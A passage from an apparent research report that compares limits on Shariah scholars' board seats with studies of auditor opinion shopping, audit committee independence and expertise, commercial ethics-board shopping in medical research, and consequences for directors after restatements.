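| UAE | Three in the country and 15 worldwide | One member of each board may exceed 15; the regulator may exempt Emiratis from both limits |
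| Pakistan | Three Islamic banks, for members other than a bank's resident scholar | At least two non-resident members of each board must serve no other Islamic bank |
| Indonesia | Four institutions | |

Malaysia's and Pakistan's rules on sharing scholars between banks make different trade-offs. Malaysia's rule gives a bank most of a scholar's attention but may leave the scholar more dependent on that bank. Pakistan's lets some scholars keep several clients but prevents any two banks from having identical boards.

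The UAE limit could require many new scholars. In 2009, Funds@Work found 31 scholars sharing 150 positions there, and the busiest had 19. With three positions each, the country would have needed at least 50 scholars to fill them. The real number would be lower, because the UAE standard counts all the companies in one group as a single seat.

### After a limit takes effect

Malaysia's experience suggests that a strict limit does not have to leave seats empty. About a year after the limit began, Wright found an unusual mix of people on Malaysian boards, including a former chief justice of Sudan and a Canadian who had written a constitution for Afghanistan, both recruited by one bank. By 2019, according to Kachkar and Yilmaz, Malaysia's nine fully Islamic commercial banks had 45 Shariah board seats, an average of five each. The limit may not be the only reason, since a Malaysian institute was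 also working on a qualification for scholars.

Daud Bakar, Malaysia's best-known Shariah scholar, had to leave the Shariah boards of Malaysian banks because he sat on the central bank's board. One bank's chief executive told Wright that it would help to clone him "several thousand times". Funds@Work still counted 36 positions for Daud Bakar in 2009, 21 of them in the Gulf. A limit that counts only domestic seats can open up those seats without giving a busy scholar more time, which is a reason to count seats worldwide, as the UAE does.

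The UAE has also tried to train more scholars. In August 2022 the central bank's Higher Shari'ah Authority encouraged Islamic financial institutions to appoint Emiratis as trainee members of their Shariah boards. The measure resembles the apprenticeship Elgari wanted, but it does not show that the limit had caused a shortage. Sharjah24's *CBUAE urges IFIs to appoint Emiratis in Internal Shari'ah* (2022) describes it as part of a policy to employ more Emiratis in finance.

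The evidence from both countries covers who filled the seats, not whether the boards rejected more products after the limits took effect.

### The New York Stock Exchange's rule

The New York Stock Exchange has a softer rule for audit committees. A member may serve on the audit committees of more than three public companies, but only if the listed company's board determines that this does not impair the member's ability to serve effectively, and discloses that determination.

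A similar rule for Shariah boards would have made dozens of firms explain in 2009 how a scholar with 77 positions had time for them. It might have led some to choose a less busy scholar, just as disclosure led many of the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's study to avoid conflicts of interest when they could. But the directors who decide whether someone is too busy have usually helped to choose that person, and a bank that wants a famous name on its certificate has little reason to decide that the scholar is too busy.

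## Records of firms changing reviewers to get a better opinion

Audit records are better evidence of firms changing reviewers than counts of board seats, which cannot show whether a bank replaces scholars who refuse to approve its products. Listed companies publish an audit opinion every year, along with the auditor's name. Researchers have used these records since the early 1980s to look for opinion shopping, in which a company changes auditors to get a better opinion.

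### Why comparing opinions before and after a change is misleading

Early US studies looked at companies that changed auditors after a bad opinion and found that the new auditor generally did not give a better one. Some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that this test was flawed. Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year, but its business has since got much worse and its auditor is about to warn that it may not survive. It hires a more lenient auditor and receives another clean opinion. The opinions before and after the change are the same, so the test shows no improvement, even though the company has avoided a warning.

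The test also leaves out companies that keep a lenient auditor because a new one might be stricter. It doesn't distinguish companies seeking a more favorable opinion from those that only want a lower fee.

### Lennox's method

A better test compares the opinion a company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite decision about its auditor. Nobody can observe that other opinion, so Lennox estimated it from the experience of other companies:

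1. Use data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that dismissed them to estimate what makes a bad opinion likely. The factors include last year's opinion, profit, debt, size, growth and whether the company changed auditors.
2. Predict each company's chance of a bad opinion twice, once as if it had kept its auditor (P0) and once as if it had hired a new one (P1).
3. Test whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when P0 was higher than P1, after allowing for other reasons to change, such as rapid growth or financial trouble.

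The model in step 1 adds up a company's characteristics to give a score, then uses the bell curve to turn the score into a probability. In the US data that Lennox later studied, changing auditors lowered the score by 0.68 if the company had received a bad opinion the year before, and raised it by 0.17 if that opinion was clean. The table applies these figures to two invented companies that would score 0.5 and −1.8 if they kept their auditors.

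| Last year's opinion | Chance of a bad opinion from the old auditor (P0) | Chance of a bad opinion from a new auditor (P1) | Choice that helps the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69% | 43% | Dismiss |
| Clean | 3.6% | 5.2% | Keep |

One company's dismissal of its auditor after a bad opinion doesn't prove that the opinion was the cause, because the company may have had another reason. But if thousands of companies tend to keep or dismiss their auditors depending on which lowers their chance of a bad opinion, the opinion is probably influencing the decision.

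Lennox first applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. He found that they would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors. British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, so the result might not have held in the United States, where companies had to report changes promptly.

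### Dismissals in the United States

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) repeated the test with US data from 1996 to 1998, covering 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor. About 7% of the opinions were bad, and nearly nine in ten of those were going-concern warnings. Companies were again more likely to dismiss an auditor when a new one was less likely to give a bad opinion.

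Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. In these cases, the change reduced the predicted chance of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686, it raised the chance by about two points. Earlier researchers had looked at all dismissals together, which helps explain why they found no significant improvement.

The 17% includes every dismissal where the company stood to gain, whether or not anyone caught the company shopping for a better opinion, and some of those companies would have changed auditors anyway. It may also include companies that dismissed their auditor out of anger. New auditors were more lenient mainly towards companies with a bad opinion the year before, and a company might dismiss the auditor who gave that opinion without expecting a better one.

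Lennox did check one innocent explanation. In 163 cases the company gave a reason for the dismissal, most often that it wanted lower fees. Leaving these cases out hardly changed the result.

The timing of the dismissals also suggests shopping. Dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping came a median of 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for other dismissals. A company that waits has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and it leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. It may also have spent longer looking for someone lenient.

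### What the audit committees did

US companies also had to disclose whether their audit committees had recommended or approved a change of auditor. Lennox studied the 684 dismissals at companies with audit committees. The committees approved 38% of the dismissals he attributed to opinion shopping and 65% of the others.

A committee that did not approve a dismissal may have objected to it or may have taken no part in the decision. Lennox used the number of committee meetings to distinguish between the two. Committees did not meet significantly less often when a company appeared to be shopping for a better opinion, which suggests they were objecting. This evidence is indirect, since committees can meet for many other reasons.

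Independent members were more likely to leave an audit committee that, according to Lennox's model, had disapproved of the auditor's dismissal. He found no clear pattern among members with ties to management. Companies did not disclose whether members had resigned in protest or management had removed them. Either way, when managers shopped for an auditor, the committee responsible for preventing it tended to end up with fewer independent members.

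The figures cover only dismissals that went ahead, so they may understate the committees' influence. If a committee persuaded managers to keep a strict auditor, the data would show only that the company kept its auditor. Lennox's data also predate the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made the committee directly responsible for hiring the auditor.

### After the 2002 reforms

Companies seem to have continued shopping after the Act, although studies disagree about which opinions they shopped for. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) studied auditors' opinions on internal controls, a type of opinion that the Act introduced. Internal controls are safeguards against errors in the accounts, such as a rule that an employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. The auditor must give an adverse opinion if a flaw in these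 controls creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will go uncaught. Auditors can honestly disagree about whether a flaw is that serious, so a company can look for one who will decide it is not.

Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,361 annual observations, from 2005 to 2011, of companies that started the year with a Big Four auditor. The observations included 322 auditor dismissals. The companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep their auditors.

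The evidence of shopping was strongest in cities where audit firms competed closely for business. In less competitive cities, the main version of the test found no significant shopping. In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, competition between reviewers can also make shopping easier. The evidence was stronger for dismissals in the second half of the year, as in Lennox's study. It was weaker for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another, so some companies may have found the leniency they wanted at smaller firms.

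Newton and colleagues found no sign that these companies were also shopping to avoid going-concern warnings, although they did find such shopping in data from before the Act. Fewer than 1% of the companies in the later sample received such a warning, so most had little reason to try to avoid one.

Companies in financial trouble have much more reason than others to change auditors for a better opinion. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, a 2019 paper by Jong-Hag Choi and three co-authors, covers about 3,560 US companies that had made a loss or had negative cash flow. According to *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper, opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level.

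The summary says that an estimated 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. This figure includes every company that kept or changed its auditor when doing so gave it the better chance of avoiding a going-concern warning. Many companies that never thought about the opinion would have made that choice by accident. The definition also partly explains why only 16% of the shoppers received warnings, compared with 28% of the other companies.

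The companies' later outcomes are more informative. Among 142 that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. Only the shoppers that changed auditors were more likely to have errors in their accounts. The researchers think new auditors are easier to pressure because, as in DeAngelo's account, they have not yet recovered the cost of the first audit.

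An earlier version, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, also covers fees. A company might change auditors because it sincerely disagrees with the old one, or because it wants one who will give in to pressure. In the second case, the new auditor might expect extra pay for the risk. Companies that appeared to be shopping for opinions did pay their new auditors more. The higher fees are consistent with buying leniency, but an honest auditor might also charge a troubled company more, because its accounts take longer to check and its investors are more likely to sue.

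### Changing the partner

A company can sometimes get a different reviewer without leaving its audit firm. Carl Bass, a member of Arthur Andersen's internal standards group, questioned some of Enron's accounting. Andersen then removed him from the Enron account under pressure from Enron's management.

In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) looked for the same practice in China, where the partners in charge of an audit have to sign the report. They applied Lennox's method to companies' changes of audit partner, using 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012. Companies appeared to obtain better opinions by changing partners. They were more likely to succeed when they were economically important to the audit firm. They were less likely to succeed when the firm was a partnership instead of a corporation, possibly because partners are stricter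 with each other when more of their own money is at risk.

Where opinions improved after a change, the new partner also tended to give clean opinions more often than the old one. This makes the result more convincing, because it suggests that the partners differed and not only that the company changed. Companies that successfully shopped for a better opinion also reported less reliable earnings.

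Chen and colleagues chose China partly because they expected to find opinion shopping there. Audit firms competed fiercely for clients, faced little risk of lawsuits and had weak controls over their own partners. The practice may be less common where audit firms have more to lose.

An audit firm may remove a partner whom an important client dislikes, even if audit offices are generally stricter with large clients, as Reynolds and Francis found in the United States.

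### Higher profits after a new auditor arrives

A company may want a new auditor because the old one objects to part of its accounts. Many figures in the accounts are estimates. If a company buys a machine for $10 million and expects it to last five years, it might record a cost of $2 million a year. If it decides the machine will last ten years, the annual cost falls to $1 million and its profit rises by the same amount, although the business itself has not changed.

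In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) studied the filings of 1,528 US companies that changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015. In the three years before a change of auditor, an average of 2% of companies a year raised their profit by revising an accounting estimate at their own discretion. In the three years after, the average was about 4.5%.

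Reorganising companies might revise all sorts of estimates and happen to change auditors. To test this, DeFond and colleagues looked at revisions that lowered profit or resulted from an outside event, such as the end of a lawsuit. An auditor would have little reason to object to these, and they did not become significantly more common after companies changed auditors.

Companies that made revisions that raised profit after changing auditors were more likely to correct their earnings downwards later, and their shares did worse. These revisions were more common when the company had changed auditors in the last quarter of the year or after a disagreement with the old auditor.

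This is stronger evidence of harm than a clean opinion alone, because later corrections suggest that some of the reported profit was wrong. But DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knew what they were allowing. A new auditor knows less about the business and may simply believe managers who say that a machine will last ten years. The company would benefit either way, so it does not need to find a dishonest auditor.

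### Escaping a mistaken refusal

Some companies have a good reason to look for a second opinion, because the first reviewer has made a mistake.

*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2019) studies US companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another. The companies did avoid going-concern warnings by moving, but Chen, Francis and Hou think most of the shopping they found was meant to avoid undeserved warnings. Successful shopping was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, which were less likely to deserve a warning. Successful shoppers tended to choose offices that seldom gave warnings by mistake, and their later earnings were more reliable than those of unsuccessful shoppers.

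This is consistent with the evidence of harm from changing audit firms. A company that moves between offices still has to satisfy the same firm, which knows its history and would suffer if the new office made an error, but a company can escape that scrutiny by leaving for a smaller firm.

A rule against every second opinion would protect some bad decisions by reviewers. Later events can help show whether the new opinion was right. If a company goes bankrupt or corrects its accounts after a new auditor gives it a clean opinion, that suggests it bought leniency or found a reviewer who missed the problem. The old auditor may have been wrong if the company's accounts stay sound for years.

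### When companies cannot change auditors freely

From around 2000, South Korea required listed companies to keep any auditor they chose for three years. From 2006, it also required them to change audit firms after six years, but the government later dropped that rule.

*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) uses data from 2000 to 2009 to examine companies that were forced into the auditor choice they would have preferred. It estimates their preferences from companies that were free to choose. Companies that had to keep an auditor they would have kept anyway received more clean opinions and had more accounting irregularities. They were also more likely to rehire the auditor once they were free to leave. Companies that had to change auditors but would have changed anyway gained no such advantage.

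The threat of immediate dismissal cannot explain the auditors' leniency during a compulsory three-year term, but the hope of another term might. Lenient auditors seem to have had a better chance of renewal. A fixed term for Shariah scholars, like Pakistan's, could have the same weakness if the bank decides on renewal.

The Korean evidence is not settled. The study cites earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found that requiring companies to keep their auditors reduced opinion shopping and requiring them to change auditors increased it. Lee and colleagues compared whole periods under different rules, while the newer study tested whether the outcome forced on each company matched its estimated preference.

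### Commercial ethics boards in medical research

Medical research has a closer parallel to Shariah boards, because its reviewers judge whether a project is ethical. In the United States, research on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a panel of at least five members that can also demand changes to a study or reject it. Most boards belong to universities, but a drug or device company can pay a commercial board to review its study.

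In 2008 and 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a company could get a dangerous study approved. Kutz (2009) told a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* that they had invented a company, a researcher with a fake medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of products that pose a serious risk. The investigators sent the study to three commercial boards.

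One board approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for small changes, including simpler language in the consent form. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe". It had accepted a false statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale, which it could have checked in a public database. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

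The other two boards raised so many objections that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the study "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the researcher's fake licence.

The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent the board a plan to add a clinic to a study involving surgery, and five others asked about its services. The companies may have thought the board was genuine and wanted a quick answer, so their interest does not prove they were looking for leniency.

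The test shows that a company could have received two refusals and then found a board to approve the same study, but not how often real companies do this. Three boards are also too few to estimate how many would approve a bad study, and the investigators had picked boards with relatively light paperwork.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Its mistake came to light only through an undercover investigation. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the board then agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and later closed.

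In 2002 the FDA proposed requiring companies and researchers to tell a review board about any earlier reviews of the same study, which would have made shopping for a favorable board easier to detect. It dropped the proposal in 2006 after concluding that shopping was not enough of a problem to justify a rule. But because no one had to report earlier refusals, there was little systematic evidence of how common shopping was.

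Commercial boards, which are independent of research institutions, reviewed 48% of research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to GAO. Mergers, partly the result of private equity investment, reduced the number of these boards over the same period. A company that wants another opinion may therefore have fewer boards to choose from, but each remaining board has more influence.

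A 2024 FDA assessment found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. This is partly because there are few independent boards, but it also means the FDA gave too little weight to how much research each board handled. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years.

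An inspection mainly checks whether a board follows the rules. GAO reported in 2023 that the responsible agencies had never assessed how well the boards protect people. It suggested several ways to assess this, including mock studies like the one its investigators had used. The agencies met with experts in 2023 and 2024 but did not adopt a new method.

### What it would take to measure fatwa shopping

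No comparable dataset measures fatwa shopping. Bankers have described it in interviews and the press, but nobody has been able to estimate how often it happens or how much it changes the rulings customers see.

Lennox's method requires data on bad opinions as well as good ones, and his US data contained 1,321 bad opinions from which he could estimate when an auditor was likely to give one. Islamic banks publish approvals but seldom refusals, so a researcher cannot estimate how likely a board was to refuse a particular product. Counting dismissals would also miss some opinion shopping, because a bank can buy a fatwa from a consultancy without removing anyone from its own board.

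There may also be too few dismissals to study. Kachkar and Yilmaz found 238 fully Islamic commercial banks with named scholars. If these banks replaced their boards as often as the companies in Lennox's US sample dismissed their auditors, there would be about ten cases a year, and collecting as many as he had would take around 80 years. Banks may replace individual scholars more often, but researchers would do better to study products, because one bank can submit many in a year.

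A regulator that wanted to measure fatwa shopping would need banks to keep at least these records:

- every product they submitted to a scholar or consultancy, with the date and the contracts
- every answer, including refusals, informal advice and requests for changes
- every scholar's appointment and departure, with the reason and who made the decision
- what later checks found when someone compared the bank's transactions with the ruling.

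The regulator could then estimate how likely a bank's own board and other scholars each were to approve a product. If banks tended to replace their scholars or seek approval elsewhere when other scholars were much more likely to approve, this would be evidence of shopping for opinions. The later checks would help show whether customers had suffered, at least on factual points.

The regulator could run a smaller test without waiting for years of records by sending the same fictitious product, with a clear breach hidden in the contracts, to a dozen scholars and consultancies. If ten refused and two approved, a bank could get the product approved by asking enough reviewers, whether or not any bank had tried.

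## Studies of corporate audit committees

In Lennox's data from the late 1990s, audit committees often withheld approval when a company dismissed its auditor, apparently to get a more favorable opinion from another. At the time, many committees included former employees or people who did business with the company. US regulators and then Congress required every member to be independent. Researchers have tested whether this made company accounts more reliable.

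### The rules of 1999 and 2002

Before 1999, US stock exchanges expected audit committees to include independent directors but largely left each company's board to decide who counted as independent. In September 1998 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave a speech about the poor quality of company accounts and announced a panel on strengthening audit committees. In December 1999 the SEC approved new rules for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ and gave them 18 months to comply.

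An audit committee now needed at least three members, all of them independent. The rules excluded:

- anyone who worked for the company or had done so in the previous three years
- close relatives of its executives
- executives of another company whose pay the listed company's own executives helped to set
- on NASDAQ, anyone who received more than $60,000 from the company on top of directors' fees, or whose employer received $200,000 or more from it.

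A board could exempt one audit committee member from the independence requirement in unusual circumstances. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes ... Benefit Investors?*, found that about 2% of the companies they studied did so, including Apple and Costco. The companies said they wanted to keep the member's experience and expertise.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made full independence of audit committees a federal requirement. It bans consulting and other side fees to members in any amount, while NASDAQ only limits them. The SEC's rules extend the ban to indirect payments, such as fees to a law firm in which the member is a partner. The Act also excludes people affiliated with the company, which can rule out a director with a very large shareholding.

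The Act also gave the committee more power. Besides hiring the auditor and setting its fee, the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also give employees a confidential way to report concerns about the accounts. The *Audit Committee Guide* (2024), a handbook for members by the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, adds that the committee should monitor the performance of the company's internal auditors.

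None of these tests bars a friend of the chief executive.

### Measuring manipulated profits

Researchers can rarely watch managers manipulate accounts, so they look for profits that are hard to explain. A company's profit differs from the cash its business brings in because accountants may record a sale before the customer pays or spread the cost of a machine over several years. Accountants call this difference accruals. Every company has them, but managers can also use them to change reported profit, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay.

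Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, looked for unusual accruals at 687 large US companies in the early 1990s. The method predicts a company's accruals from those of other companies in its industry. Leaving out a very small constant term, the formula is

expected accruals = b × (growth in sales) + c × (property and equipment)

Klein's estimates averaged 0.03 for b and −0.08 for c. The estimate of c is negative because depreciation of buildings and machines reduces profit without using cash that year.

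Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets owns $600 million of property and equipment, and its sales grow by $100 million. Its expected accruals are 0.03 × $100 million − 0.08 × $600 million, or −$45 million. It reports a profit of $60 million and operating cash flow of $90 million, so its actual accruals are −$30 million. Its profit is $15 million higher than the formula predicts, and this difference, equal to 1.5% of assets, is its abnormal accruals.

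The median gap in Klein's sample was about 4% of assets, ignoring its direction. Klein ignored direction because managers sometimes have reasons to understate profit, such as lowering the price in a management buyout.

Abnormal accruals do not prove manipulation. A company that stocks up before launching a product may have unusual accruals for an honest reason that the formula does not account for. The measure is better suited to comparing groups of companies than to judging a single company.

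### Mostly independent or fully independent

Klein found that abnormal accruals were typically about a third smaller at companies where outsiders made up a majority of the audit committee than at those where they were a minority. Klein allowed for company size, debt, recent losses and several other characteristics. But abnormal accruals were no smaller at companies with fully independent committees than at the rest.

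A majority of outsiders can outvote the other members, which may be why replacing the last insider made no detectable difference. Insiders also know the business, and a company with a small board may struggle to find enough outsiders for every committee.

The exact threshold of one half may not mean much, because in a simpler version of the test the result disappeared when Klein moved the dividing line to 40% or 60%. The final version of the study, published in 2002, is somewhat more favourable to independence. According to Kim and Klein, it found better reporting as the percentage of independent members rose, but still no benefit from full independence.

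Klein also found that abnormal accruals were about 60% smaller at companies where an outside director with at least 5% of the shares sat on the audit committee. Only about a dozen companies had such a member, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a rule that excludes very large shareholders may remove some of the people with the most to lose from false accounts.

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that the companies chose their own committees. A company that cares about honest accounts may appoint more outsiders and also manipulate its profits less, even if the outsiders have no effect. The same problem affects *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000), which found that technology, health care and financial services companies involved in fraud had audit committees that were less independent than those of other companies in their industries. Later studies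 of fraud, accounting corrections and accruals have reached different conclusions about whether full independence helps.

### When full independence became compulsory

The 1999 rule allowed a better test because it forced companies to change their committees. Of the 1,122 companies Kim and Klein studied, 52% had a fully independent audit committee in 1998, and 41% had one that also had at least three members. The other 59% would have to change their committees to comply.

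Kim and Klein first looked at share prices on eight occasions when news about the rule came out, from Levitt's speech to the SEC's final approval. If investors expected the rule to improve companies that did not yet comply, their shares should have done better than those of companies that already complied. Suppose the companies that did not comply gained 1.3% and the others gained 1.0% over the same days, after allowing for market movements. The extra 0.3% would be the value investors placed on the change.

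They found no significant difference. The shares of companies that had already had to correct their accounts, or had large abnormal accruals, did no better, although these companies should have had the most to gain. The shares of companies with only two independent directors did worse, perhaps because those companies would have to find and pay at least one more.

Share prices reflect only what investors expected, so Kim and Klein also examined the companies' accounts. They compared 536 companies that did not comply in 1998 with 384 that did. They measured how each group's accounts changed between the year before Levitt's speech and the year after the compliance deadline. If the rule worked, reporting should have improved more in the group that had to change.

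It did not improve significantly more. Restatements, which are formal corrections of published accounts, became more common in both groups. The change in abnormal accruals was also about the same.

Kim and Klein considered several reasons why they might have missed a real benefit:

- Investors may have expected the rule before Levitt's speech, so that share prices already reflected it. Kim and Klein searched a year of earlier news and SEC announcements and found only one speech that touched on the duties of audit committees.
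- Investors may have doubted that the exchanges would enforce the rule. But companies that did not comply gained no more when Congress was passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the SEC and shareholders could enforce.
- Companies may have complied only on paper, by moving independent directors they already had onto the audit committee.

Kim and Klein link the last possibility to the law professor Roberta Romano, who wrote the 2005 article *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. They say Romano considered the Act's provisions window-dressing.

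Their evidence against this criticism is weak. Companies that did not comply in 1998 added independent directors to their boards, but no more than already compliant companies that started with the same number. This would be expected if all boards were slowly becoming more independent and the rule mainly led to reshuffling.

### How both studies can be right

Klein found a benefit from having a majority of outsiders on the audit committee, but no further benefit from having only outsiders. In Klein's sample, 87% of committees had a majority of outsiders and 43% had only outsiders, so about three-quarters of the committees that fell short of full independence already had a majority. If the same was roughly true in 1999, that year's rule would have done little for most of the companies it affected.

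Klein compared companies that chose their own committees, while Kim and Klein examined what happened when companies had to change theirs. An independent committee may work well when a company's directors want one but badly when they appoint it reluctantly.

The later study also does not rule out a large benefit. Its figures imply that the rule reduced the odds of a restatement by about 29% at companies that had to change, relative to the others, but the margin of error runs from a 65% reduction to a 42% increase. About a third of the companies did not fully comply in 2002, which would also make any benefit harder to detect.

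Restatements are an awkward measure because a company restates its accounts only if someone finds the error. Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and Varma (2009), in *Voluntary vs. Forced Financial Restatements*, found that companies with more independent boards and audit committees were more likely to have restated voluntarily than to have been forced to. If independent committees prevent some errors but also reveal others that would have stayed hidden, the number of restatements may hardly change.

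Kim and Klein suggest that the SEC consider asking Congress to replace the full-independence requirement with a duty to disclose who sits on the committee. Their results give good reason to doubt that the last step to full independence was worth much on average. But they provide little evidence about the effect of letting managers dominate the committee, because few companies did so even before the rule.

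### Who chooses the members

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or when no such committee existed. When these companies appointed an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence.

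Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) examined the same issue for audit committees in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*. By then the reforms had removed chief executives from nominating committees, but directors said chief executives still had a say. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) cite two sets of interviews in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*. In one, 73% of directors said chief executives influenced the choice of audit committee members. In the other, 53% said chief executives had significant influence over the nomination of new directors.

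Bedford and colleagues tested whether powerful chief executives used their influence to avoid close supervision. They expected them to avoid having accounting experts on the audit committee, who are better than other members at spotting doubtful figures. Their data contain 21,039 annual observations of US companies from 2006 to 2017. They rated each chief executive's power by formal position, shareholding, experience, prestige and social ties to the nominating committee.

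In an average year, a company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee. That chance fell by about 23%, to roughly 10%, when the chief executive was in the top quarter for power rather than the bottom quarter. Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to have experts who were experienced, eminent and socially independent of the chief executive. When they had such an expert, that person was less likely to chair the committee.

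These choices seem to have affected the accounts. Where the committee lacked a strong expert, powerful chief executives were more likely to use accounting estimates to match or just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

Selection by the company is a more likely explanation than experts turning down companies with powerful chief executives. Bedford and colleagues reasoned that experts would be less reluctant to join a company with a good reputation and little risk of lawsuits, but the pattern was no weaker at such companies. Experts were also no more likely to leave powerful chief executives, and were not paid more for working with them. None of these tests can observe an expert declining an offer.

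Social ties to the nominating committee were an important part of the result. A rule that removes the chief executive from the committee leaves this influence in place. In a 2020 letter to shareholders, which Bedford and colleagues cite, Warren Buffett wrote that chief executives seeking directors look for cocker spaniels, not pit bulls.

### Friends on the committee

Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, looked for friendships between chief executives and audit committee members at US companies from 2004 to 2008, after the Act had made full independence compulsory. As a proxy for friendship, they used a commercial database to check whether the two belonged to the same clubs, charities or other organisations outside work.

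About 40% of the roughly 2,000 companies had at least one such tie, according to Accounting Today's *Study: CEOs Have Too Many Friends on the Audit Committee*. On average, nearly half of the audit committee members at those companies had one.

Companies whose chief executive had friendship ties to audit committee members bought fewer services from their auditors and showed more signs of manipulated profits. Their auditors were also less likely to warn that the company might not survive or to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Ties formed through work or education had no significant effect. Regulators can find a shared employer more easily than a shared golf club, so a rule about social ties could easily catch the ties that had no significant effect and miss the friendships.

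The study does not show that friendship made members more lenient. As Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest, a chief executive who already wants to manipulate profits may choose friends for the committee. Either way, the written tests fail to identify the members least likely to object. Worse results on average do not mean that the committees do nothing, so the researchers overstated their findings when they wrote that "in reality these committees offer little to no monitoring at all" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2013).

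Bruynseels wanted regulators to consider making companies publish these ties. Disclosure might backfire, as it did in some of the experiments on paid advisers. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, using decisions about research spending and the chief executive's bonus. Directors who were friends with the chief executive cut research by more and awarded higher bonuses when the friendship was public than when it was secret. In another experiment, shareholders who knew about the friendship were more likely to agree with the directors' cuts.

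Some ties that look suspicious may help. Christensen, Omer and colleagues studied audit committees that included a former partner of the company's audit firm. The audits were better, although the companies were less likely to dismiss the firm, as might be expected if former partners went easy on old colleagues. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the audits also cost less and the companies reported sooner. This may be because the former partners knew what to ask the auditor for.

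### Members who understand accounts

Evidence that expertise helps audit committees is more consistent than evidence that full independence does. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) compared 159 US companies that restated their profits in 2000 or 2001 with 159 that did not, matched by size and industry.

| | Companies that restated | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
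| Average share of independent members on the audit committee | about 94% | about 94% |
| Audit committee had an independent member with a background in accounting or finance | 15% | 33% |
| Board had an independent member with such a background | 18% | 44% |

The difference in expertise remained after Agrawal and Chadha controlled for company size, past performance and other features of the board. The lack of a difference in independence is less informative because most committees in both groups were fully independent.

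Expertise could matter more than independence because audit committees at the time typically met only two or three times a year. A member who had prepared accounts might notice in one meeting that a company was recording sales too early, while an independent member without that background might not know what to ask.

Well-run companies may find it easier to attract experts, which could explain why companies with experts restated their profits less often. Companies that restated their profits had also performed worse beforehand, which may have given their managers a reason to exaggerate. Agrawal and Chadha adjusted for this difference, but could not adjust for every difference between the two groups. They also counted all experts alike, but Bedford and colleagues found that powerful chief executives avoided the strongest ones.

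For a Shariah board, the equivalent would be a scholar who can read both contracts under Islamic law and the bank's transaction records. Wright's interviews suggested that such people were scarce, so requiring more independence could make it harder to find members who understood what they were approving.

### What directors lose when the accounts are wrong

In the approval inequality, a reviewer has less reason to approve something wrongly if exposure would harm them. In *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, Srinivasan (2005) measured this harm for directors of 409 US companies that restated their accounts between 1997 and 2001.

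| Type of company | Outside directors who left within three years |
|---|---|
| Restatement reduced past profits | 48% |
| Similar industry and performance, no restatement | 33% |
| Restatement increased past profits | 28% |
| Restatement for technical reasons | 18% |

Directors were most likely to leave when the company had overstated its profits. They were also more likely to leave if they sat on the audit committee or if the error was more serious. Directors of companies with restatements also lost 25% of their seats on other boards, and audit committee members lost more than other directors did. Directors of similar companies without restatements lost fewer, so poor business results alone probably don't explain the losses.

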